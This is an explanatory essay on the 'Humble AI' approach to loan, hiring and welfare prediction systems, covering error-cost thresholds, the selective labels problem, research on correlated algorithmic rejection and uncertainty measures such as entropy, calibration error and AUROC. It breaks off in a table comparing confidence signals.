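# Humble AI: systems that show their uncertainty and limits to the people who decide

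## What is Humble AI, and what harm is it meant to correct?

A bank runs a loan application through a machine-learning model, which compares the applicant with past borrowers and returns a prediction score of 0.85. If the scores are accurate, about 85 of every 100 applicants with that score would repay. The bank lends only at 0.9 or above, so it refuses the loan. Most of the people it turns away at 0.85 would have repaid, and the bank will never find out which ones.

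Humble AI is an approach to building and using AI systems that gives more weight to people who may be wrongly refused. It involves scepticism about a system's predictions, curiosity about the people it would refuse, and commitment to not distrusting the trustworthy. *Humble AI* (Knowles, D'Cruz and colleagues, 2023) sets out the approach for predictions that open or close opportunities, such as whether someone will repay a loan, appear at a bail hearing or keep a child safe. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, and the decision-maker is the loan officer, recruiter or judge who sees the output and decides. The paper focuses most on the harm of misrecognition, which means wrongly classing a trustworthy or suitable person as untrustworthy or unsuitable.

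### From humble trust to Humble AI

The idea comes from moral philosophy, in work on distrust between people by Jason D'Cruz, a philosopher at the University at Albany. *Reasons to Renounce Distrust* (D'Cruz, 2017) discusses a flight from Detroit to Minneapolis on which a passenger fell unconscious. A Black physician two rows away offered to help, and a flight attendant told her that the crew wanted "actual physicians". D'Cruz understands distrust of this kind as declining to rely on someone because they seem ill-willed, incompetent or lacking in integrity. Suspicion is enough, even without a firm belief that the person will fail. D'Cruz also thinks that distrust tends to confirm itself, because it alienates people and can provoke the behaviour that the distrustful person fears. His remedy is to entrust people with something of value even while the suspicion lasts, so that they can show what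 they are like.

By 2019 D'Cruz had named this stance "humble trust" and given it the three parts that later became part of Humble AI. He argued that distrust carries risks too, and that they fall on people who have done nothing to deserve them. Philosophers had mostly treated distrust as the safe alternative to trust.

*Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards et al., 2022) applied the idea to machine learning. Bran Knowles, who works on computing at Lancaster University, wrote it with D'Cruz and with John Richards and Kush Varshney of IBM Research. The paper, which they called exploratory, tied scepticism to the features a model uses, curiosity to the outcomes it learns from, and commitment to its error costs and thresholds. In 2023 the same four authors published a refereed article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, that gave the approach its present name.

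Others use the phrase differently. The software company DataRobot introduced a product feature called Humble AI in June 2020, before either paper. *Humility in AI* (Khatry, 2020) explains that customers write rules that detect an uncertain prediction and then override an outlying value, substitute a "safe" prediction or make none. In *AI Predictions 2022*, the credit-scoring company FICO uses the term for models that attach an uncertainty score to each decision and switch to a simpler fallback model for customers whose decisions are uncertain. A medical group that includes the physician Leo Anthony Celi has a framework for curiosity and humility in AI that advises doctors. *Beyond overconfidence*, by Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, calls the framework BODHI, and MIT News covered it in March 2026. Like Knowles and her co-authors, all of these groups are interested in systems that register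 their own uncertainty, but they do not necessarily share the concern with wrongful refusal. A lender using DataRobot's rules could decide that the "safe" prediction for a doubtful applicant is that they will default, and refuse the loan.

### Scores, thresholds and the price of an error

A prediction score becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold, the score at which the answer changes from no to yes. Knowles and her co-authors use "positive" to mean a prediction that the person will do what the organisation wants, such as repay a loan. A false positive is then a borrower who receives the loan and defaults, and a false negative is someone the bank refuses who would have repaid. In medicine and fraud detection, however, a "positive" usually means that the test found the disease or the fraud, so a wrongly accused person counts as a false positive.

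Where should the threshold go? The standard answer, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives, is to choose whichever action has the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that the applicant repays, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Lending goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Refusing goes wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Lending is the cheaper action when

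(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose a default costs the bank 9 units and a wrong refusal costs it 1. The threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. If 100 applicants all score 0.85, lending to them produces 15 defaults at 9 units each, a cost of 135. Refusing them produces 85 wrong refusals at 1 unit each, a cost of 85. So the bank refuses all 100, and by its own figures it is right to. If the bank instead sets the cost of a wrong refusal at 3 units, refusing the group costs 255 while lending still costs 135. The threshold falls to 9/12, or 0.75, and all 100 get their loans, even though the applicants and the model are the same.

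Ratios like this are realistic. *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), a widely used research dataset of 1,000 credit applicants from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, includes a cost table that assigns 5 to accepting a bad customer and 1 to turning away a good one. That gives a threshold of 5/6, or about 0.83.

Elkan objects to that table on accounting grounds. When a bank refuses someone, its cash position is the same whether or not the person would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. Recording zero for any refusal, a gain of 1 for a repaid loan and a loss of 5 for a default fixes the problem and leaves the threshold at 5/6. But the correction makes it clear that the 1 in the original table was the bank's forgone profit, and that the applicant's own loss was not included.

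Humble AI is meant to close this gap, which is a moral choice more than a technical one. Knowles and colleagues concede in *Humble Machines* that the financial consequences of misplaced distrust are difficult to link to an organisation's profits. They propose that review boards weigh the two errors, but give no method for deciding whether a wrong refusal should count as 1, 3 or 9. The lower threshold also harms some borrowers, because 15 of the 100 applicants it admits default, and missed payments damage their credit records.

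The threshold also depends on what the organisation believes about people in general. The same rule can be stated in terms of evidence, by comparing how common an applicant's record is among people who repay with how common it is among people who default. With costs of 9 and 1, and equal numbers of reliable and unreliable applicants, the bank should lend when the record is more than 9 times as common among those who repay. If the bank wrongly believes that only a quarter of applicants are reliable, it will demand a ratio of 27, because its mistaken pessimism multiplies the effect of the high cost it assigns to defaults. (The appendix to *Humble Machines* prints this rule with the two costs swapped, but its definitions and diagrams agree with the version here.)

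### The argument about "distrustful AI"

Knowles and her co-authors call a system "distrustful" when its owners have tuned it to avoid trusting the untrustworthy, even if that means refusing people who deserved a yes. Any distrust belongs to the people who build and own the system, not to the software, and the people it makes decisions about may reasonably infer that distrust from a refusal.

The argument still depends heavily on the word "distrust". In a later chapter, *Trust and Distrust*, D'Cruz distinguishes distrusting a person from merely not trusting them, since one can also take a neutral attitude of "wait and see". A bank that refuses a loan at 0.85 because defaults are expensive might only be cautious. *Humble Machines* avoids this difficulty by defining distrust as an unwillingness to accept the consequences of being wrong about someone, which makes every refusal below the threshold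 distrustful by definition. The definition is legitimate, but it doesn't establish how a refusal feels to the person refused, which the last part of the argument depends on.

The argument begins with the claim that, as false positives become more expensive, the threshold moves into the tail of the data, where weak correlations have undue influence and irrelevant features may decide the outcome. A higher threshold always refuses at least as many people who would have repaid as a lower one does, but the point about weak correlations is less secure. Elkan advises training the model in the ordinary way, then applying the cost-based threshold to its probabilities. A bank that does this uses the same features with the same weights at 0.9 as at 0.5, and ranks its applicants in the same order. An irrelevant detail that shifts scores by two points will decide some cases near the threshold, whether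 the threshold is 0.9 or 0.5.

A better version of the worry is that probabilities in the tail are harder to estimate because fewer past cases lie there. Some models are also bad at extremes for other reasons. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type, tend to produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1. But *Humble Machines* supports this part of its argument with illustrative curves, not an experiment. Its example of software that rated job candidates higher on video when they had a bookcase behind them illustrates a spurious correlation, but has no evident connection with a high threshold.

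The argument about feedback is stronger. A refused applicant has no chance to repay, so the refusal produces no data that could correct it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose the model is wrong about the group at 0.85, and 95% of them would repay. Even with the cost of a default set at 9, the bank should lend to them, but it has no repayment records that would reveal the mistake. If the threshold is too low, the bank can see the mistake because the defaults appear in its accounts. Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit agency may record that they repaid. Lenders can also approve some doubtful cases to learn from them. Without such evidence, mistaken refusals persist in a way that mistaken approvals do not.

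This can get worse when officials expect to find many cheats, because a high refusal rate then looks to them like success. *Humble Machines* uses the example of Indiana's automation of welfare eligibility, which the political scientist Virginia Eubanks described in a 2018 book. The state wanted to cut waste and fraud, but thousands of people lost benefits they were entitled to. Automated messages gave the reason as "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility", which could mean as little as a missing signature.

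Refusals can then spread from one system to the next. Landlords, insurers, phone companies and some employers look at credit scores. Someone who misses payments during a stay in hospital gets a lower score, and the landlord's software receives the score but not the reason for it. Knowles and her co-authors compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character when circumstances explain it better. Proxies such as postcodes do similar damage. An applicant whom one system turns away from a flat in a wealthy district rents in a poorer one, and the new postcode counts against them later. These examples show that refusals can spread this way, but not how often they do. A credit score can also be relevant to the next decision, so reusing it is a mistake only where the second system would have done better with the facts behind the score.

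### Repeated refusal across 156 employers

The best recent evidence on repeated refusal comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. They cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings.

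Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in pymetrics' database. A score above 0.5 means "recommend", and a lower score means "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications score below 0.5, and the researchers treat these as rejections because employers are unlikely to look at them again. The choice of random profiles is relevant to the feedback problem because they are not profiles of people who did the job badly. The models learn who resembles the current staff, and the training that the researchers describe includes no test of how people unlike the staff would have performed.

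Bommasani and colleagues tested whether the models rejected the same people repeatedly. They compared the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied with the share expected if each decision were independent. The observed share was higher whatever the number of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. As a rough check, four independent decisions that each reject 41.8% of applicants would reject about 3% of people every time, although rates vary by position and the researchers' own baseline allows for that. Among people who made ten applications, 4% were rejected every time. News coverage emphasized that figure, but it describes only about 21 people, because just 522 made exactly ten applications. About 84% of applicants applied only once, so they could not have been rejected repeatedly.

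The mechanism differs a little from the one in *Humble Machines* because the models shared an input instead of using one another's outputs. The shared input was the applicant's game results, which pymetrics keeps and reuses for up to 330 days. In 42 cases, different employers shared the same model, so a second application received the same score.

The researchers then ran a simulation in which pymetrics scored a random sample of applicants with 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. Most people cannot apply everywhere, so the researchers also limited each person to positions related to those they had actually applied for. It then took 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

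For contrast, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and found that rejections looked independent across firms. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the experiment's designers had made the invented candidates about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and able people would do better at several firms under any competent method of selection. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality and say they cannot tell whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well, so their study establishes that refusals were correlated but not that applicants were misrecognised.

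The racial findings do not depend on knowing how qualified the applicants were. American guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as a sign of adverse impact if the gap is statistically significant. Pooled over all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black, 53.3% of Asian, 56.8% of Hispanic and 58.3% of white applicants, so no group fell below the four-fifths threshold. The researchers argue that the guidelines apply job by job, and on that basis 10.62% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.32% against Asian applicants. Those positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications and 14.74% of Asian applicants' applications. At the most successful group's rate, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

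Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and adverse impact is a reason to investigate an employer but does not prove that the employer broke the law. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for a general audience, describes the tools as increasing racial bias. The data cannot support that claim because they do not show how the same employers would have chosen without the tools. Harver, the vendor that owns pymetrics, did not answer Lichtenberg's (2026) request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, a report in *Fortune*.

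For the argument about distrustful AI, these results document repeated refusal by linked systems. But they did not require an extreme threshold, because the cut-off was 0.5, which the cost formula gives when the two errors are weighted equally. Giving more weight to wrong refusals would let more people through, but it would not by itself stop the models from preferring the same people each time.

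### Does misrecognition make the public distrust AI?

The most ambitious claim in *Humble Machines*, by Knowles and colleagues, is that people distrust AI because it treats them as untrustworthy. The paper describes three ways this happens. Trustworthy people resent having to supply evidence that they cannot produce in the required form. Repeated refusals demoralise them and may weaken their incentive to behave well. Unexplained exclusion breeds contempt for a whole class of things rather than one bad instance, so anger at a single credit model becomes suspicion of AI in general.

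Each of these is believable between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust says that most philosophers would accept talk of trust in governments or robots only to the extent that it shares important features with trust between people. We therefore need to find out whether a refusal by software hurts in the way that the flight attendant's did.

The paper presents the claim as a "novel theory" that may explain one reason for public distrust, and supports it with cases and research on human relationships. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal fits the theory well. A self-learning system used doubtful risk indicators to pick out suspected fraudsters, and innocent families suffered crushing debts and had children taken away. The theory is less suited to the British Post Office scandal, in which accounting software reported shortfalls that did not exist and the authorities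 prosecuted more than 700 people who ran branches. The false accusations plainly injured people, but the software made no prediction about anyone's character and had no threshold to adjust. It was faulty, and the public could conclude from the scandal simply that computers make mistakes.

Doubt about AI's performance is the main rival explanation, and *Humble Machines* acknowledges that much of the literature favours it. The paper responds that people prefer human deciders even where AI does better. But that preference doesn't rule out doubt about performance, because people may not know or believe that the AI does better.

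Another rival explanation is that people object to a decider without feeling or conscience, whatever its error rate and even if they have never been wrongly refused anything. Participants in *In AI We Trust?* (2019), a study of how far people trust decisions made with AI, raised this objection to AI in high-stakes decisions such as criminal sentencing. One thought that AI cannot make a moral decision, however good its data. Others trusted the process more because a machine would keep a judge's emotions in check. Nobody brought up empathy or morality in the low-stakes scenario.

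Another difficulty is that people can resent an AI system only if they know one was involved, and the authors admit that many of their mechanisms presuppose this knowledge. Lichtenberg points out that some of the applicants in the pymetrics data were in effect shut out of several companies without knowing it. They may lose confidence in themselves or in employers, but it is hard to see how they would come to distrust an algorithm they had not heard of, unless they read about the scandal later, and that news would affect accepted and refused applicants alike.

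A wrongful refusal harms the person refused whether or not it turns the public against AI, so the moral case for counting false negatives does not depend on that effect. To test for the effect, researchers would measure trust in AI among people whom a system had wrongly refused, rightly refused or accepted, and compare them with people who had received the same answers from a human. If Knowles and her co-authors are right, the people whom a system wrongly refused should be the most distrustful, and they should also distrust AI systems that had never judged them. Neither of their two papers reports such a comparison.

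## What do the three principles ask, and of whom?

D'Cruz wrote the principles of humble trust for people. Knowles and colleagues kept his wording and applied the three principles in turn to a model's features (the facts it receives about a person), its labels (the recorded outcomes it learns from), and its thresholds and the weight given to each kind of error. They took their methods mostly from work that computer scientists had published before anyone spoke of Humble AI.

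### Scepticism: assume that something is missing

D'Cruz asks for "skepticism about the warrant of one's own felt attitudes of trust and distrust". A model has no felt attitudes, so Knowles and colleagues apply the doubt to its predictions and ask developers to assume that the model lacks information that could be relevant. As a principle of Humble AI, skepticism means doubting the prediction, not the applicant, although their paper also uses the word for the stance of a distrustful organisation that treats every ambiguous fact as evidence against the applicant.

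The paper's examples are ways to consider more evidence. Credit agencies allow people to add a note of up to 200 words to their file, though "Humble AI" reports that no lender's software is known to process these notes. Some lenders in East Africa use mobile phone records to assess people who have no bank account. American football's "Rooney Rule" requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate for a coaching job, which gives them information they would otherwise lack. With better evidence, a lender can wrongly refuse fewer people and also lend to fewer who default, whereas a lower threshold reduces wrongful refusals only by admitting more people who default.

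The technical method is active feature acquisition, in which a system collects facts about a person one at a time and decides after each whether it needs another. Inspired by criminal law, where the prosecution must supply the proof, Bakker, Tu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Reasonable Doubt* that the decision-maker should carry the "burden of uncertainty". In their example, a hiring manager is choosing among applicants with familiar schools and employers on their CVs and others, equally qualified on average, who have taken unusual routes. If the manager collects the same information about everyone, decisions about the unusual applicants will be wrong more often, because the training data contains few people like them.

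Such a system needs a model that can work from an incomplete file, a rule for choosing the next fact and a rule for stopping. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (2025) describes the standard way to choose, which is to score each uncollected fact given what is already known and acquire the one with the highest score. Bakker and colleagues base the score on how far each fact is likely to move the probabilities of "yes" and "no" apart. Their main contribution is the stopping rule. Most earlier systems set the same limit on the number of facts collected for each person, whereas theirs keeps collecting until the expected error is the same for everyone.

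Let h be the model's current probability that the applicant is suitable, and count the true outcome as 1 or 0. If h is accurate, the outcome is 1 with probability h, which leaves a gap of 1 − h, and 0 with probability 1 − h, which leaves a gap of h. The expected gap is therefore 2h(1 − h). If the organisation sets a target β for this error, the system stops when h reaches either of the values

h = ½ ± ½√(1 − 2β).

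A target of 0.18 gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A plain "yes" at 0.9 is wrong only 10% of the time. The target is higher than 10% because it also includes the small gap between 0.9 and 1 when the answer is right.

Suppose an applicant's past employers rarely appear in the training data, and her CV gives a probability of 0.55. That lies between the two stopping points, so the system requests a work sample, the fact with the highest score. She does well and the probability rises to 0.74. The system then requests a structured interview, which raises it to 0.92, and she goes through. Another applicant, from a well-known firm, might reach 0.92 on his CV alone. An employer that read only CVs and required 0.6 would have refused her. If her work sample had been poor, the probability might have fallen to 0.1, and the employer would have refused her with the same confidence. The decision about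 her is as reliable as the one about him, whether or not it is in her favour.

Bakker and colleagues tested the method on a Mexican household survey, with 70,305 records and 99 features for predicting poverty, and on a standard income dataset, but not on hiring. In the Mexican data, the system collected more facts about rural households, which were harder to classify, without being told which households were rural. For a given level of accuracy, it spread errors more evenly than a system with equal budgets. When the researchers set a demanding target, however, the system ran out of useful facts about many households before reaching either stopping point. Even with all 99 features, the model was right only 75.9% of the time. The researchers advise decision-makers to hold off in such cases and ask whether they are collecting the right facts.

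A more awkward problem for Humble AI is that equally reliable decisions can still produce unequal misrecognition. Suppose two groups each have 200 applicants, and everyone stops at exactly 0.9 or 0.1. In the first group, 100 people are suitable, so 100 stop at each point and the employer refuses 10 suitable people, a tenth of the total suitable. In the second group, only 60 are suitable, so 50 stop at 0.9 and 150 at 0.1. Of those 150, 15 are suitable, so the employer refuses a quarter of the group's suitable people.

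Bakker and colleagues derive other stopping points that equalise false negatives. These need data on each person's group and set different confidence thresholds for different groups, which the researchers accept could seem unfair. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (2019) also warns, citing earlier research, that directly equalising error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

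The applicant also bears part of the burden of uncertainty, because she sat a test and an interview that her conventional rival avoided. The researchers acknowledge that the loss of privacy may fall most heavily on minorities. They reply that their system collects only what it needs for each person, in keeping with the data-minimisation rule in European privacy law. That is a good answer if the alternative is to collect everything about everyone, but a weaker one if it is to give everyone the same short form.

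### Curiosity: find out about the people below the line

The second principle is "curiosity about who might be unexpectedly responsive to trust and in which contexts". In practice, an organisation gives opportunities to some people it would normally refuse and records what happens. It needs to do this because it otherwise sees outcomes only for the people it accepts, which is known as the selective labels problem. The simplest method that Knowles and colleagues suggest is to widen the threshold into a grey band and decide at random within it, so two nearly identical applicants might receive different answers. An employer could return some rejected candidates to the pool and use their interview results to refine the model.

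Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, shows how to explore without a lottery. Imagine a stream of applicants whom a lender cannot tell apart. The lender gains 1 − c from a repaid loan, loses c on a default and gets 0 from a refusal, so it breaks even when a share c of borrowers repay. It has seen n outcomes, of which s were repayments, and its estimate of the repayment rate is p = s/n. It also values each later applicant a little less than the one before, by a discount factor γ. The value of its position is then

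V(n, p) = max{ p − c + γ[ p·V(n+1, p⁺) + (1 − p)·V(n+1, p⁻) ], 0 },

where p⁺ is the new estimate if the next borrower repays, (s + 1)/(n + 1), and p⁻ is the new estimate after a default, s/(n + 1). The term p − c is the expected gain or loss on the next loan. The square brackets hold the value of everything afterwards, including what the lender learns from that loan. The 0 is the value of refusing, and the lender should lend whenever the rest comes to more than 0.

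Suppose c is 0.6 and γ is 0.9, and one of two borrowers has repaid. The estimate is 50%, so the next loan has an expected loss of 0.1. But if the next borrower repays, the estimate rises to two-thirds, and lending to everyone from then on is worth at least (0.667 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.67. Multiplying this by the 50% chance of repayment and the discount factor gives 0.30, which is more than the expected loss, so the lender should lend. If 20 of 40 borrowers have repaid, the estimate is still 50%, but one more repayment would raise it only to 51%. The chance that the estimate will rise above c is now too small to justify the expected loss, so the lender should refuse. Wei proves that, in general, the threshold starts low and rises towards c as evidence accumulates.

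Real applicants differ. When there are a limited number of applicant types, Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, runs a separate policy of this kind for each. For richer data, a classifier and repeated resampling supply the inputs. Knowles and her co-authors cite this version as an example of curiosity.

This curiosity is rather limited. Wei counts a refusal as 0 because nobody can observe what the refused person would have done, so the early leniency comes from the lender's interest in its own future returns. A lender may include borrowers' gains and losses when it sets c, but the method doesn't require this. Once the policy starts refusing, no new outcomes arrive, so the refusals become permanent. If the first few borrowers of some type happen to default, everyone like them may be refused from then on, even if most would have repaid. Wei also considers a lender that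 cares as much about applicants far in the future as about the next one. That lender should always leave some chance of acceptance, which seems closer to what D'Cruz had in mind, but the result doesn't specify how large the chance should be.

Exploration harms several parties. The lender loses money on bad loans, and borrowers who default damage their credit records. Later applicants face a stricter threshold than earlier ones with the same record, which Wei calls "sequence unfairness". Knowles and colleagues describe the approach as safe exploration that stops short of undue harm, but its safety depends on the value someone chose for c.

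*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) provides better evidence on how curiosity affects hiring. It uses a large American company's records on applicants for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science to compare the company's recruiters with two models that choose whom to interview. The standard model picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model scores each applicant by the most optimistic estimate the data allows, so if two applicants have the same prediction, the one whose prediction is less certain scores higher.

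| Who chooses the interviewees | Interviewees the company hires | Interviewees who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Company recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

The curious model led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model, but still did far better than the recruiters. These hire rates are estimates, because Li and colleagues had to use the results of similar applicants who were interviewed to infer how people who never got an interview would have fared. "Hired" also means that the applicant received and accepted an offer, so if interviewers were prejudiced, the applicants they rejected for that reason would be counted as poor quality. The researchers had job performance ratings for only a small group. An unsuccessful interview also does little harm. A judge who releases a defendant out of curiosity,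 or a social worker who leaves a child in a home that may be unsafe, takes a much larger risk, mostly with other people's safety.

### Commitment: accept the cost

The last principle is "commitment to abjure and to avoid distrust of the trustworthy". Knowles and colleagues take it to mean changing the model or the process around it even when this makes decisions slower or more expensive. One such change is the review board, which should weigh the two errors before anyone builds the system. After launch, the organisation should keep checking who is refused and why. It should also give each refused person an explanation, presented as suggestive rather than final, and tell them how to appeal.

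The other main measure is deferral, in which the system passes a case to a human when it is too uncertain to decide. This works only if the system's stated confidence is accurate, and Knowles and colleagues note that modern neural networks are notoriously overconfident. They propose making the human review visible to the people it concerns and, in some cases, letting them talk to the reviewer. Their 2023 article adds that humans can imagine themselves in an applicant's place and recognise excuses that an algorithm cannot. That may be true, but human reviewers can also misrecognise people. In the records that Li and colleagues studied, a recruiter's inclination to interview someone had almost no relationship to whether the company eventually hired them.

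The three principles also imply different actions for the same people. For an applicant just below the threshold, scepticism implies collecting another fact, curiosity implies a trial acceptance, and commitment implies referral to a human reviewer. Knowles and colleagues use the same grey band to illustrate both random acceptance and deferral, but don't say how an organisation should choose between them. It would make sense to look for more information first, since that may settle the case without the risk of a trial acceptance, and then divide the unresolved cases between human review and trial acceptance.

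### From the person judged to the person judging

All of these requests apply to the people who build and deploy AI, and are meant to benefit decision subjects. Knowles and colleagues say in a footnote that they are concerned with decision subjects' distrust of AI, which they expect to differ from that of decision-makers. The first attempt to apply the principles in a working product shifted the emphasis towards the decision-maker. In *Humble AI in the real-world*, Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for recruiters on a large hiring platform. Knowles is a co-author, and the stated purpose is still to reduce harm to people whom a model wrongly passes over, but the prototype is mainly a new screen for the recruiter.

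In the design that Nair and colleagues describe, scepticism means a reminder that the model's predictions are uncertain. The system measures this uncertainty by hiding random parts of a candidate's profile and scoring it again. This shows how fragile the score is but, unlike active feature acquisition, adds no new facts about the candidate. Curiosity means letting recruiters explore what-if scenarios by choosing how many candidates with uncertain rankings they want to see. The design has no step in which the model learns how rejected candidates would have done. Commitment means a commitment to values beyond the model's performance, but the ranking format limits this. In their tests, a recruiter sees 50 profiles from a pool of 1,000. However much weight the employer gives to wrongful refusals, 950 people remain unseen, and one candidate can enter the 50 only if another leaves.

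The applicant loses most from this change. The prototype gives applicants no way to supply missing evidence, find out that the ranking was doubtful or appeal against it. Recruiters can switch the humble mode off, so it protects applicants only if the recruiter leaves it on and reads the extra profiles. In return, the design is much easier to adopt, because it needs only the scores from an existing model. A platform can add it without retraining anything or persuading employers to hire people at random. It also shows the doubt to a recruiter, who can act on it that day and may see merits in a CV that the software missed.

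### Can anyone check it, and can a machine be humble?

Knowles and her co-authors do not say how wide the grey band should be, how many trial acceptances are enough or what rate of false negatives is too high. A company could therefore appoint a review board, send a few cases to a human and call its system humble, and there would be no clear basis in the principles for disputing the claim.

Parts of the approach can be measured, though. Bakker and colleagues use an index of how unequally expected error is spread across people, which is zero when everyone faces the same risk. This is a poor test on its own, because a system that collected no facts and gave everyone the same probability would also score zero. The share of refusals that were mistakes would be more useful. A lender could estimate this by approving a random sample of the applicants it would have refused and counting how many repay.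 If 150 out of 200 did, about three-quarters of its refusals would be wrong. The lender could publish that figure with the weight it gives each kind of error, so that outsiders could debate whether the balance was acceptable. The objection holds against the principles as written, but an organisation that practised curiosity would have most of what it needs to answer it.

The other objection, a philosophical one, is that humility is a virtue and software cannot have virtues because it has no character. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes the philosopher Karen Jones, who held in 1996 that we can rely on machinery but can trust only things that have wills. If a machine cannot be trustworthy in that sense, it is hard to see how it could be humble about whom it trusts.

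Knowles and colleagues largely agree, since they attribute any distrust to a system's owners and not to the software. Jones's view allows for this, because she counts firms and government bodies among the things that have wills. A bank can therefore be humble in how it sets a threshold, even though the model that applies the threshold cannot. The name "Humble AI" still encourages people to attribute humility to the software. A bank that describes its software as humble may seem to have dealt with the problem, even though the bank still decides where to set the threshold, how much weight to give a wrongful refusal and what right of appeal to offer.

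## How can a system measure what it does not know?

A system that passes uncertain cases to a human, or warns a recruiter about them, needs a numerical measure of its uncertainty. Systems that output scores or classes attach a probability to each possible answer, and most measures of uncertainty start from those probabilities. Systems that write text need other signals.

### Entropy

Suppose a hiring model sorts applicants into strong, possible and weak matches. Shannon entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the three classes:

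H = −Σ p log p

To calculate the entropy of a prediction in bits, a system multiplies each class's probability p by log₂ p, adds up the results and reverses the sign. If a model gives one applicant probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for three classes, the entropy is 0.137 + 0.216 + 0.216, or about 0.57 bits. If it gives a second applicant 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.529 + 0.530 + 0.500, or about 1.56 bits. The maximum for three classes is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which occurs when each class gets a third, so the model is close to guessing about the second applicant.

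Entropy is a reliable measure of uncertainty only if the model's probabilities are reliable. A prediction that puts 0.99 on a wrong answer has low entropy. Entropy also does not depend on which classes share the probability. An even split between "strong" and "possible" has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does an even split between "strong" and "weak", where a mistake could harm the applicant much more.

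### Calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a system perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of right answers equals the confidence. Of 100 answers at 0.8, 80 should be right. Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups them into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

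ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of answers in that bin that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. Suppose 100 answers fall into two bins. The first has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.90, and 48 of them (80%) are right. The second has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.60, and 26 of them (65%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

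Guo and colleagues found that a small, older neural network was about as confident as it was accurate on a standard set of images. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Dividing the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen on held-out cases, corrected most of the mismatch on most datasets.

Corrections like this don't always help. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested five of them on 21 classifiers, using tables of data like those that banks and employers hold. The best correction cut log-loss, a penalty that is heaviest for confident mistakes, by 14% on average. Platt scaling, a common choice, reduced log-loss only about half the time, and several of the strongest models seldom gained from any correction. Where corrections made results worse, part of the reason may be that the classifiers had fewer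 cases to train on, because each correction needs its own held-out data.

Expected calibration error is very sensitive to the number of bins, as *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that the measured error shrinks as the test set grows, even if the model is no better calibrated.

For Humble AI, the more serious weakness of calibration error is that errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose 200 loan applicants all score 0.85. Of the 100 with conventional records, 80 would repay, and of the 100 with unusual records, 90 would. In total, 170 of the 200 would repay, which is 85%, so the calibration error is zero. A bank with a threshold of 0.9 would refuse everyone, including the group with unusual records, which meets its standard. Because of the selective labels problem, the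 bank would also miss the mistake, since it never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid.

### Discrimination

When Manokhin and Grønhaug ranked their classifiers on a measure related to expected calibration error, the winner was a rule that gave every case the average rate. Such a rule is honest about how often it is wrong, but gives no clue about which answers are wrong. The missing quality is discrimination, meaning how well a confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones. (The word has nothing to do with unfair treatment here.)

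The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win. If C⁺ is the confidence of the right answer and C⁻ that of the wrong one, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the formula as

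AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻).

Ties count as half a win, so a system that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.5, no better than chance. A perfect signal scores 1. The three invented systems below each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

| Confidence the system gives | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
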